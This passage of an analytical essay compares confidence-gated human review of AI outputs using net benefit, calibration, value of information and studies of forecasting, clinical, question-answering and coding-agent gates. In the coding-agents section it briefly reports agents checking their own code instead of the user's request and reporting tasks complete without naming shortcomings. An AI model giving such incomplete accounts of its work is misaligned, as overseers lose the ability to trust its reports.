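For gate A, the whole interval, 1.0% to 3.9%, was on one side of the threshold. If an error cost 200 euros instead of 100, the threshold would be 2.5%, which is inside the interval. Statisticians disagree about what to do when the threshold falls inside the interval.

One approach is to require statistical evidence before adopting a model. In a 2008 paper, Vickers and colleagues described how to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference in net benefit between two strategies. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recalculate the difference. They repeat this at least 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

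By 2023, Vickers and three co-authors were arguing against using such intervals to decide whether to adopt a model. Their paper on confidence intervals in *Decision curve analysis* compares the problem to choosing between two buses to a train station. The data suggest that one bus arrives in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the traveler has to take one and should take the first. Similarly, a doctor with a patient in the room has to decide whether to do a biopsy and can't wait for another study.

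Requiring statistical significance would also rule out useful models. In the paper's example, a model tested on 600 patients has a net benefit of 0.167 at a threshold of 10%, against 0.157 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to nine fewer biopsies per 100 patients, but it just misses significance. At a threshold of 7.5%, a study would need about 12,000 patients to establish the benefit, and at 5%, even 250,000 might not be enough.

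Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, describe without endorsing the opposing view that replacing an established practice too early can impose unrecoverable costs, so a risk-averse decision-maker may want stronger evidence before switching. Both papers suggest calculating the probability that a strategy is best, which is easier to interpret than whether an interval includes zero.

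If the operator of a gate must choose now, I think there is a strong case for choosing the option with the highest estimated net benefit. But an operator who currently reviews everything can often wait. Another month of full review would also produce a correct label for every output, and the operator would not get most of those labels with the gate on. Waiting makes sense if that information is worth more than the extra reviews cost.

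Value-of-information analysis estimates the most that further auditing could be worth. Suppose an error costs 200 euros, and the operator thinks there is a 75% chance that 1.5% of the released outputs are wrong and a 25% chance that 3.5% are. The average is 2%, below the 2.5% threshold, so the best choice for now is to leave them unreviewed. But if the true rate is 3.5%, reviewing all 8,000 would save 16,000 euros. Knowing the true rate would be worth 0.25 × 16,000 = 4,000 euros per batch, so the operator shouldn't pay more than that for further audits unless the results will also apply to later batches. If an error costs 100 euros, both possible rates are below the 5% threshold, so more auditing would be worth nothing for this decision.

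A real audit reduces uncertainty but doesn't remove it all. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) extends the calculation to a study of a given size. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) uses the extended calculation to choose the study's size, maximizing the expected gain for everyone the decision affects minus the cost of collecting the sample. An operator could choose the size of an audit the same way.

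### What to measure again after a change

An audit describes the system, inputs and reviewers at the time. After a change, the operator needs new measurements:

| What changed | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| The AI model or its confidence score | Error rates among escalated and released outputs, and the net benefit of the cutoff |
| The inputs, such as a new supplier's invoices | The same, separately for the new inputs, and the average loss from an error |
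| The reviewers, their instructions or their workload | Catch rate, spoil rate and review time |
| Only the cost of a review or an error | Nothing, but recalculate the threshold and net benefit from the existing data |

If an update raised the error rate among gate A's released outputs from 1.9% to 6%, the review queue might look the same as before. A continuing audit of 400 released outputs per batch, however, would find about 24 errors instead of seven or eight.

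Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, go further and use the audit to adjust the cutoff automatically. People check every output below the confidence cutoff and a small random share, *γ*, of those above it. The operator sets *α*, the share of all errors that may escape review. An error in a random check raises the cutoff, and an error in the ordinary queue lowers it slightly:

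$$\text{raise by } \eta\,\frac{1-\gamma-\alpha}{\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{lower by } \eta\alpha$$

The step size, *η*, controls how fast the cutoff moves. With *γ* at 5% and *α* at 30%, an error found in a random check raises the cutoff by 13 steps, while an error found in the queue lowers it by 0.3 of a step. The first adjustment is much larger because each error found in a random check represents 20 errors among the outputs above the cutoff.

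Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape approaches *α* even if the scores are uncalibrated and the system keeps changing. The share differs from *α* by at most (1/*η* + 1/*γ*) divided by the expected number of errors so far. With a step size of 0.01 and *γ* at 5%, this bound guarantees only that the share is within 24 percentage points of the target after 500 expected errors, and within one point after 12,000. In tests on safety screening, text annotation and data labeling, the results were usually close to the target.

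The proof assumes that the human checkers never make mistakes. The method also controls the share of errors that escape review, not net benefit, so its cutoff can escalate too many or too few outputs. The operator should still use the same random checks to compare the error rate among released outputs with the threshold.

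## What have studies of confidence gates found?

Few studies of confidence gates calculate net benefit. Most report how well the confidence scores rank errors, how many outputs people would review and how many errors would remain. Readers can often use those counts to work out when a gate would have a higher net benefit than both reviewing everything and reviewing nothing.

### The Columbia River study

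The Columbia River study by Yu and colleagues is an exception because it compares gates by total cost, using the values given earlier (1 for a review, 100 for a missed dangerous day and 3 for a false alarm). The researchers trained a model on August-to-November days before 2011 and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onward. It was right on 92.7% of the test days. In the main comparison, simulated reviewers never make mistakes.

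One gate applied Chow's rule to the model's own confidence. The other used a second model to estimate the error probability from six kinds of signal, including confidence, disagreement within the first model and how unusual the day's data were.

| Policy | AUROC for errors | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate using confidence alone | 0.869 | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| Gate using six signals | 0.889 | 44.0% | 0.567 |
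| No review, with decisions that account for costs | – | 0% | 0.596 |
| Review everything | – | 100% | 1.000 |

The richer gate ranked errors better than the simple gate but cost more overall. It sent 13 more days in every 100 to human review, and the errors it released cost slightly more, at 0.127 per day against 0.106. Compared with the best policy without a gate, the simple gate saved 0.180 per day and the richer gate only 0.029.

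The likely reason is that the threshold is very low, at 1%, on days that the model classifies as safe. The second model had to learn to recognize such small risks from 1,195 days with about 98 errors. AUROC doesn't reveal a problem in such a small part of the range.

A third gate, an older hand-built rule, caught 93.2% of the errors, more than any other gate. But it sent 74.8% of days to review and cost 1.244 per day, more than reviewing everything would. The reported figures imply that it released only six errors, all of them missed dangers.

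Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other prediction models. The six-signal gate did better than raw confidence for six of the 13 models, counting the original. When they recalibrated the confidence scores on the same data used for the six-signal gate, the average difference between the two gates was 0.008 per day, which could easily be chance. Most of the benefit of the second model therefore seems to come from recalibration, not from the extra signals.

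The researchers varied the weight of a missed danger from 1 to 500 times that of a review. As the weight increased, the share of days that the six-signal gate escalated rose from 1.7% to 44.0% and then stayed there. At a weight of 5, the gate did slightly worse than releasing every prediction, with a loss of 0.275 per day against 0.268. Its loss was 19.2% lower than that of releasing every prediction at a weight of 10, and 78.4% lower at 100.

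The last figure favors the gate because it compares it with an automatic system that uses the model's original 50% decision rule, which ignores the costs. By my calculation, that system costs about 2.63 per day. Changing the rule cuts the cost to 0.596 without any reviewers and achieves almost 99% of the gate's saving.

Yu and colleagues then simulated reviewers who made random mistakes. Without review, 92.7% of final decisions were right. Review raised this to 93.6% when reviewers were right 95% of the time, but lowered it to 91.3% when they were right 90% of the time. Reviewers must be right more than 93% of the time to improve the results, because the model was already right on 93% of the days the gate escalated.

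This break-even point is for accuracy, and cost can move the other way. With reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, a gate that allowed for their mistakes made the right decision 84.2% of the time, at a cost of 1.563 per day. It was less accurate than the plain automatic system but had a lower cost because it missed fewer dangerous days. Its cost was still much higher than that of the automatic system with the better decision rule.

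At ten other river stations, the model was wrong on between 33.6% and 82.8% of days. The confidence gate sent at most 35.6% of days to reviewers at any station, and it never had the lowest loss of the policies compared. The six-signal gate had a safeguard that set the error probability to at least 50% on days unlike the training data. Every day at every station triggered the safeguard, so the gate sent all of them to reviewers. Reviewing every day had the lowest loss at eight of the ten stations.

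The safeguard worked, but a gate that escalates every case no longer selects which ones to review, and the low cost depends on perfect reviewers with unlimited time. When the researchers set reviewer accuracy at 95% and the share of days reviewed at half, the six-signal gate's cost was 1.773 per day and the confidence gate's was 1.778. The task was also easy at the original site, where a model using only the month was right on 94.1% of days.

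### Reviews per error in intensive care

In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, a different team, also Yu and colleagues, used hospital records to test a gate on predictions of whether patients would stay in intensive care for more than 72 hours. The model made 222 errors in 1,000 predictions. The gate combined the model's confidence with scores for the quality of its explanations and their agreement with medical guidelines, and deferred 235 predictions to doctors. Of these, 81 (34.5%) were wrong, compared with 18.4% of the predictions it released.

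| Which 235 predictions doctors review | Errors among them | Errors left if doctors correct 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Those the gate selects | 81 | 157 |
| The least confident | 82 | 156 |
| A random selection | 52 | 180 |

The gate clearly beat random selection, but the scores for explanations and guidelines contributed nothing. Ranking by confidence alone led to the same decision for 99.4% of patients. The researchers relate their gate to the earlier complementarity-driven deferral (CoDoC, 2023), which they say made AI-assisted chest X-ray readings more reliable.

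The study puts no price on errors or reviews, so the following calculation is mine. The gate removes about 65 errors with 235 reviews, or 3.6 reviews per error removed. Reviewing the other 765 predictions would remove another 113 errors, at 6.8 reviews each. The gate is therefore the best of the three policies only if an error costs between about 3.6 and 6.8 reviews. This table shows the saving compared with reviewing nothing, measured in reviews:

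| Cost of an error, in reviews | Saving from the gate | Saving from reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −41 | −467 |
| 5 | 89 | −112 |
| 10 | 413 | 776 |

This range is narrow. If a wrong prediction leads a hospital to plan a patient's care badly, the harm could easily outweigh the effort of seven short reviews, and in that case doctors should check every prediction.

The range also depends on the assumption that doctors correct 80% of the errors they see, since no doctor reviewed any of these predictions. It becomes 5.8 to 10.9 reviews if they correct half of those errors, and 2.9 to 5.4 if they correct all of them. If they correct 80% but also make 5% of the correct predictions wrong, it is 4.1 to 9.4.

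A gate that separates errors better is useful over a wider range of assumptions about how bad an error is compared with a review. In the same study, a model that predicted deaths in hospital was wrong on 32.4% of the predictions the gate deferred and 5.7% of those it released. If doctors correct 80% of the errors they review, that gate is the best policy when an error is between 3.9 and 22 times as bad as having to do a review.

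Yu and colleagues also looked for cutoffs that would keep the error rate among released predictions below a fixed limit, with 95% confidence. With a limit of 10%, the models that predicted deaths could release 86% to 97% of their predictions. Even with a limit of 20%, the main model that predicted long stays could release only 15% on average, and in half of the trials no cutoff qualified.

The researchers conclude that such a test shows which models can work without review. I would be careful with that conclusion because only about 9% to 11% of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would have an error rate of around 10% and miss every death. A limit on the error rate gives missed deaths and false alarms equal weight.

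### Answering questions and labeling data

*Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a small study from July 2026, suggests that the value of a gate depends heavily on the task. It tested Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,004 decisions from four benchmarks. Confidence was a useful signal on structured questions but had little value when the models had to fix software. The study's author considers this contrast more reliable than the exact estimates. Both models are now well behind the best ones, but later studies of other models suggest the same pattern.

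*Pinocchio* (2026) tested a method for estimating a language model's uncertainty on financial questions. Reviewing the least confident half of the answers would catch 83% of the errors, so errors were almost five times as common in that half as in the other. Of 571 answers that the method labeled reliable, 27 were wrong. An operator with perfect reviewers should leave that group unreviewed if preventing an error is worth less than the cost of about 21 reviews. However, raising overall accuracy to 95% would require reviewing 78% or 79% of all answers.

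A gate can also find the hardest cases and still release too many errors. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes an e-commerce data-labeling system that sent 305 of 1,405 test cases to people. The system's standard model was right on 39.7% of those cases and 76% of the rest. If we repeat the hospital gate calculation but assume perfect reviewers, this gate is the best policy when an error is as bad as 1.7 to 4.2 reviews. If errors are worse than that, people should label everything.

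*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) set a standard before testing a gate of this kind. On the typical task, labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 had to be right at least 85% of the time and cover at least 15% of the items. The confident labels were not accurate enough to keep without checking. On most tasks, though, the confidence scores still ranked the errors usefully, so they may be good enough to decide what to check first.

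If a model states nearly every answer with confidence, its internal activity may be a better guide to its errors than its output. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this on financial questions with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal states as input. When reviewers could check 10% to 30% of the answers, the probe caught more errors than any signal from the output for models that tend to be overconfident. It did no better than the output signals for Llama-3.1-8B, whose outputs were already informative. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

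The criterion used to rank answers for review may matter less than it seems to in theory. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared ranking answers by the chance of error with ranking them by the value of a review, which also reflects the impact of an error and whether a reviewer could fix it. When 20% of the answers were reviewed, the two rankings nearly tied on the paper's measure of exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by review value did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix.

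### Coding agents

Gating coding agents is harder because their confidence barely separates good work from bad. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic software problems. After each attempt, another agent running the same model inspected the proposed change and estimated the chance that it worked.

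| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The overconfidence is more striking than the low AUROC, but it is easier to fix. Recalibrating the GPT estimates reduced their ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but their AUROC is still 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70 that includes chance (0.5). The recalibrated estimates are therefore close to a real example of gate B.

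Kaddour and colleagues also told the inspecting agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the change was correct. For GPT, this lowered all estimates by about the same amount and didn't improve the ranking. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered estimates more for failed changes, and AUROC rose to 0.57 and 0.64, but with only 100 tasks these improvements may be due to chance. Estimates made before the agent started work ranked outcomes slightly better than those from ordinary inspection afterward, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64.

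Given these numbers, a gate could improve little on reviewing every change. About 65% of the GPT agent's changes failed, so with perfect reviewers, reviewing all of them is worthwhile if a failure costs more than about 1.5 times as much as a review. A gate would do better only if it could identify a group of changes that hardly ever fail. If a failure costs ten times as much as a review, for example, that group's failure rate would have to be below 10%.

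Newer agents fail less often, but some obvious signals are still weak. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 55,487 submissions from ten coding models. Hidden tests of what the user had asked for found failures in 8.6% of all submissions and in 8.3% of those that had passed a test the agent ran itself. The paper attributes the small difference to agents testing what they wrote instead of what the user requested.

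An operator could release the submissions that passed the agent's own tests and have people review the others. By my calculation, people would then review about 39% of the submissions and find about 41% of the failures, which is hardly better than choosing the same number at random. With perfect reviewers, this gate would be the best policy only if a failure cost between 11 and 12 times as much as a review.

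An agent's final report may be more useful, at least for some models. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of longer programming projects, found that two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of the steps they failed, while other models did so in at most 37%. A gate that escalated work with reported gaps would catch over half of the failures for those two models and fewer for the rest. It would probably escalate some good work too, because agents reported completion without naming a shortcoming in only 73% of the steps that passed.

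A high AUROC can also be misleading when evaluating agents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small language model on simulated household tasks and found an AUROC of about 0.79 when it pooled the confidence scores from every step. But successful and failed attempts differ in length, so even a score that depends only on the step number can seem to predict failure. With its most predictable output setting, the model gave a confidence of exactly 0.50 before the first step of every task in a sample of 64, so a gate at that point could not have used confidence to choose which tasks to send for review.

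Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. If some software problems are harder than others, a score can get a high AUROC by separating hard problems from easy ones, even if it can't separate good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends also reporting AUROC within each problem and testing whether the response to an alarm, such as a second attempt, solves the problem. The second recommendation is close to the reasoning behind net benefit, although a full comparison would also include the cost of the response.

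### Models that choose when to escalate

Some systems let the language model itself decide whether to escalate a case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose threshold theorem gives the best cutoff for known costs, tested how eight models make this decision. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would consider a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. Each model then received its own prediction and either acted on it or handed the case to a person.

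The prompt stated how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases but didn't mention any costs. For each model, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its decisions. The last column is my conversion of that figure into the error cost that would justify it:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
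| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite cost |

An operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would in effect be treating errors as only a fifth as serious, probably without noticing. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's figure. The figures are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to noisy data.

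The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by comparing how often it escalated with and without the accuracy information. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low for some groups of loan applications and up to 27 points too high for some groups of comments. It would therefore escalate many loan decisions that it could handle and act on many doubtful judgments about comments. An operator who checked only the average would miss both problems, so net benefit needs to be measured separately for each task.

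DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the models' behavior. They set the cost of an error at four reviews, which makes 75% the best cutoff, and counted how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

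Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen unless it could also reason at length. Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen on worked examples that showed how to calculate the expected cost of an error from the accuracy given in the prompt. The trained model then chose the option with the lower expected cost almost every time, including on the film task, which wasn't in its training data.

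However, the prompt still included the accuracy. When the researchers removed it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its share of right choices fell to about 84% across all cost ratios and to between 48% and 68% at a ratio of four. Fine-tuning had taught the model to do the cost calculation but not to recognize its own mistakes, which a gate also requires.

### When does a higher cutoff help?

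Operators often assume that a stricter gate always makes the released outputs more accurate. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves exactly when this is true. For any two confidence levels *a* and *b*, with *a* below *b*, outputs between the two levels must be no more accurate on average than outputs above *b*:

$$\text{accuracy}(a \le \text{confidence} < b) \;\le\; \text{accuracy}(\text{confidence} \ge b)$$

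Doku calls a violation an inversion zone. An operator can look for one by grouping checked outputs by confidence and seeing whether any group is more accurate than the outputs with higher confidence.

The proof is simple, as Doku acknowledges. The more useful part of the paper is about when the condition is likely to fail. Confidence gates tend to work when the system is uncertain because it has little data, and they can fail when circumstances have changed in ways the score doesn't reflect.

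Doku tested this on a system that predicts film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the confidence score. For new users, withholding the 25% of predictions with the least data reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. When Doku instead trained the system on older ratings and tested it on later ones, withholding 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% increased it to 1.035. Having many old ratings helps little once people's tastes have changed. A score based on disagreement among five models did better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

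A gate can meet the condition and still be of little use. Gate C in the running example meets it but releases everything at its original cutoff. Doku also tested a gate that assigns hospital patients to one of 12 care pathways. In 10,000 cases there were no inversion zones, but the system was right only 34.8% of the time:

| Confidence | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 to 0.30 | 5,561 | 23.1% |
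| 0.30 to 0.47 | 2,913 | 35.9% |
| 0.47 to 0.65 | 869 | 64.8% |
| 0.65 to 0.82 | 424 | 86.1% |
| 0.82 to 1.00 | 233 | 93.9% |

Suppose that letting one error through is as bad as doing five extra reviews, and that reviewers are perfect. The gate should then release a group only if fewer than 20% of its cases are wrong, and only the top two groups qualify. By my calculation, releasing those 657 cases saves 657 reviews but lets through about 73 errors, which are as bad as 366 extra reviews. The net saving is therefore equivalent to 291 reviews, or about 3% of the 10,000 needed to review every case. That might not cover the cost of building the gate.

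### Automating the confident cases

Most of these studies simulate the reviewers or assume how well they perform. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) instead ran an experiment in which people recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o, without internet access, provided a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

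In the first stage, 1,501 people saw this probability for every statement they judged. When GPT-4o put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment clearly helped. But when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI, mainly because they were too confident in their own information.

The second stage compared five policies with new participants, each of whom judged 40 statements. The policies with a gate let the AI decide the confident cases. The table includes the AI's accuracy on its own for comparison:

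| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People who see one of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

The gate did better than having either people or the AI decide every case, which is good evidence that selective review can work with real people. People were less accurate than the AI when they decided every case, so full human review would be a poor choice even if their time were free. Showing people the AI's probability in the uncertain cases made almost no difference.

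But the gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 percentage points, and people had to judge about 45% of the statements to achieve it, or roughly 28 human judgments for each additional right answer. The researchers compared the policies by accuracy and didn't subtract anything for people's time. The AI alone has the higher net benefit unless avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than about 28 judgments.

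A better AI model makes the gate less valuable. Agarwal and colleagues used their first-stage results to predict the gate's effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with internet access. Sol was right on 86.4% of the statements by itself. The best gate would send 13.9% of the statements to people but raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The same method gives a gain of 2.3 points for GPT-4o. People would make about 35 judgments for each additional right answer with Sol, compared with 20 with GPT-4o.

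The predicted 0.4 points may be too high. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the answer key, and for 12 of them the key was wrong or the statement was ambiguous. The prediction also depends on people responding to Sol as they did to GPT-4o in 2024. The participants weren't professional fact-checkers, who might correct more of the remaining errors but would also cost more.

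## When does calibration still matter?

Net benefit is calculated for one operator's costs. A developer who sells the same scoring system to hundreds of operators doesn't know those costs, so no single net benefit figure can describe the gate for all of them. The developer can instead supply a calibrated score, which every operator can read as a probability and compare with their own *c*/*L*. This is the best argument for calibration, and gate A shows what goes wrong without it.

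### Two operators, one gate

Gate A gives the 2,000 outputs in its risky group an error probability of 40%, but only 17.5% of them are wrong. Suppose two operators use the gate. Both lose 100 euros when a wrong output takes effect, and both have perfect reviewers. One pays 5 euros per review, and the other pays 20 because it needs specialists. Their thresholds for review are therefore 5% and 20%. The score of 40% is above both, so both operators send the whole group to reviewers.

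| | Review costs 5 euros | Review costs 20 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5% | 20% |
| Losses avoided | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Cost of 2,000 reviews | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Saving with gate A's score | 25,000 | −5,000 |
| Saving with a calibrated score | 25,000 | 0 |

A calibrated score of 17.5% would be above the first threshold and below the second, so both operators would make the right choice. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) makes the general point that anyone can safely act on calibrated predictions as if they were true probabilities, whatever the decision.

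Gate C, which gives the same group 4%, fails the first operator instead. Recalibration would raise the 4% to 17.5% and restore the full saving of 25,000 euros. It can't help gate B, which gives every output the same score.

Real models can have this problem too. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) cites tests of a decision model called Jev, which was well calibrated on 37 datasets but consistently underconfident on a synthetic benchmark. When one kind of error was more harmful than the other, acting on Jev's probabilities could be worse than taking its top answer.

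### Computed and tuned cutoffs

An operator can compute a cutoff from the costs, as 1 − *c*/*L*. This requires no labeled data, and the cutoff can be updated as soon as the price of a review changes, but it works only if the scores near the cutoff are calibrated. The operator can instead try several cutoffs on outputs that people have checked and keep the one with the highest net benefit. This works even with uncalibrated scores, as long as they rank errors well, there are enough checked outputs, and conditions stay the same afterward.

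Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that the best decisions possible from a score alone come from recalibrating it and then applying the threshold. If the actual error rate never falls as the score rises, moving the cutoff on the original score gives the same decisions, so tuning the cutoff is a way to recalibrate at a single point.

Recalibration can also fix a gate that changing the cutoff cannot. The backwards gate described earlier scored its risky outputs at 1% and its safe ones at 6%. No cutoff on those scores would escalate only the risky outputs, but recalibration would put the two groups in the right order.

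Perez-Lebel and colleagues also derive what miscalibration costs. When a score puts an output on the wrong side of the threshold, the expected loss in a review gate is

$$L \times |\text{actual error rate} - p_t|$$

and when the score puts the output on the correct side, the loss is zero. For the operator who pays 20 euros, this is 100 × |0.175 − 0.20| = 2.50 euros for each risky output, or 5,000 euros in total.

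They tested this formula on hate-speech detection with six models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds. Its estimates closely matched the actual gains from recalibration, with an *r*² of 0.88. ECE predicted those gains very poorly, because a badly calibrated score often still leads to the right decisions. Calibration can nevertheless be worth substantial money to an operator.

Both kinds of cutoff can fail when the data change. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a study of models that detect pneumonia in children, cutoffs tuned on validation data fell well short of the best cutoffs for the test data, by an average of 0.083 in balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity). Recalibration also helped little. It lowered the average ECE on the test data from 0.172 to 0.169 and made it worse in nine of 26 runs.

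Results for language models are mixed. *SIEVES* (2026) set a cutoff on one model's answers and applied it unchanged to another model's answers on five datasets. The scores carried over in many settings, but the paper concludes that this doesn't show that the error rate is controlled. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a cutoff set on one multiple-choice test was so strict for two of the models that it released none of their answers on another test.

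Sometimes the ranking by confidence fails as well. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found that withholding the least confident 10% of predictions helped less as the data moved further from normal conditions, and eventually did not help at all. Neither recalibration nor a new cutoff can do much to fix a poor ranking.

An operator with fixed costs and plenty of checked outputs can tune the cutoff and ignore ECE. *Chinese Decision* also advises setting cutoffs on the application's own labeled data. A developer with many customers should recalibrate, because each customer would otherwise need their own checked outputs to find a cutoff.

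### Scoring a gate for unknown costs

A developer can also average a gate's performance over all the costs that users might have. Proper scoring rules do this. They score probability forecasts in a way that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their true beliefs.

The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Its connection to review costs takes only a few steps. Suppose a gate gives an output an error probability of *r*, and measure all costs as fractions of *L*. If the output is wrong, the gate releases it at every threshold *t* above *r*, which costs 1 − *t* more than reviewing it. If the output is right, the gate reviews it needlessly at every threshold below *r*, at a cost of *t*. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

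$$\text{wrong: } \int_r^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-r)^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{right: } \int_0^r t\,dt = \frac{r^2}{2}$$

These are half the squared differences, so the Brier score is twice the gate's average avoidable loss. Net benefit belongs to the same family. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), the model with the highest net benefit at any single threshold also has the lowest Brier loss at that threshold.

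The table applies this to the three gates, with an error loss of 100 euros. The average savings treat every review cost in the range as equally likely:

| Gate | Brier score | Average saving, reviews at 0 to 100 euros | Average saving, reviews at 2 to 10 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.054 | −1,890 | 23,000 |
| B | 0.048 | 1,250 | 5,625 |
| C | 0.047 | 1,350 | 7,250 |
| A or C, recalibrated | 0.044 | 3,200 | 23,000 |

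Over the full range, gate A is the worst of the three because it loses money for everyone whose reviews cost between 17.50 and 40 euros. Over the narrower range, it is far better than B or C and as good as its recalibrated version. Recalibration is the best choice in both columns, so a developer should want it. But an operator who chose gate B over gate A because of B's Brier score would give up most of the available saving.

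Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, therefore average only over thresholds that someone might plausibly use. They tested this on four models that predict breast cancer, where experts disagree about whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The model trained with a 2% threshold in mind had the worst Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the lowest average cost over thresholds between 1.66% and 3%.

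A proper scoring rule also measures calibration and ranking on one scale, which ECE and AUROC don't. About 0.010 of gate A's Brier score of 0.054 comes from miscalibration and would disappear with recalibration. The other 0.044 comes from uncertainty that recalibration can't remove.

### ECUAS and the risk-coverage curve

The ECUAS measures from Estienne and colleagues are also averages of this kind, but they count the full loss from an answer or a rejection. In the high-stakes version (*n* = 0), a right output with error probability *r* has a loss of *r*, and a wrong one has a loss of *r* + ln(1/*r*), if there are many possible answers. The loss for a wrong output is therefore about 1.2 if the system gave it a 50% chance of being wrong, and about 4.6 if the system gave it a 1% chance.

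The choice of weights can change the ranking of gates. With *n* = 0, gate A scores 0.189, better than gate B (0.200) and gate C (0.198). With *n* = 1, the measure equals the error rate plus the Brier score, and gate A is last again. The recalibrated gate is best in both cases.

Estienne and colleagues consider it a major flaw that the area under the risk-coverage curve ignores calibration. They recalibrated VGG19, an image classifier, on a task with 100 categories, and its ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.044. The area under the curve got slightly worse, from 0.082 to 0.092, while the *n* = 0 measure improved from 0.97 to 0.50. A system that always reports how common each category is would score 1 on that measure.

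This criticism is right for users who take the confidence at face value, but it is much weaker for users who tune the cutoff, who can correct for overconfidence without recalibrating. The researchers accept this and say their measures may not suit people who find their cutoff by experiment and don't need to interpret the scores.

### Decision calibration

In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) asked which form of calibration a given group of decision-makers needs. They call a predictor decision-calibrated for that group if each member can correctly calculate their average loss in advance from the predictions alone. No member could then lower that loss by switching to another member's decision rule.

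Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and saying "I don't know" has a fixed loss between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that a predictor is decision-calibrated for everyone with losses of this form if and only if its confidence is calibrated in the ordinary sense. With perfect reviewers, saying "I don't know" is the same as escalating, and its loss is *c*/*L*. Ordinary calibration is therefore exactly what a developer needs to offer operators whose errors all have the same loss.

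Calibrating confidence across all predictions together isn't enough when some errors do more harm than others. In the Columbia River example, the expert should review a "safe" prediction if its error probability is above 1%. Suppose the model makes 1,000 predictions with 99.5% confidence and five are wrong, so its confidence is calibrated overall. If all five are among 250 "safe" predictions, the error rate for those is 2%, and the expert should check every one. The gate would release them because 99.5% confidence implies an error probability of only 0.5%. In this case, the developer needs to calibrate each kind of prediction separately.

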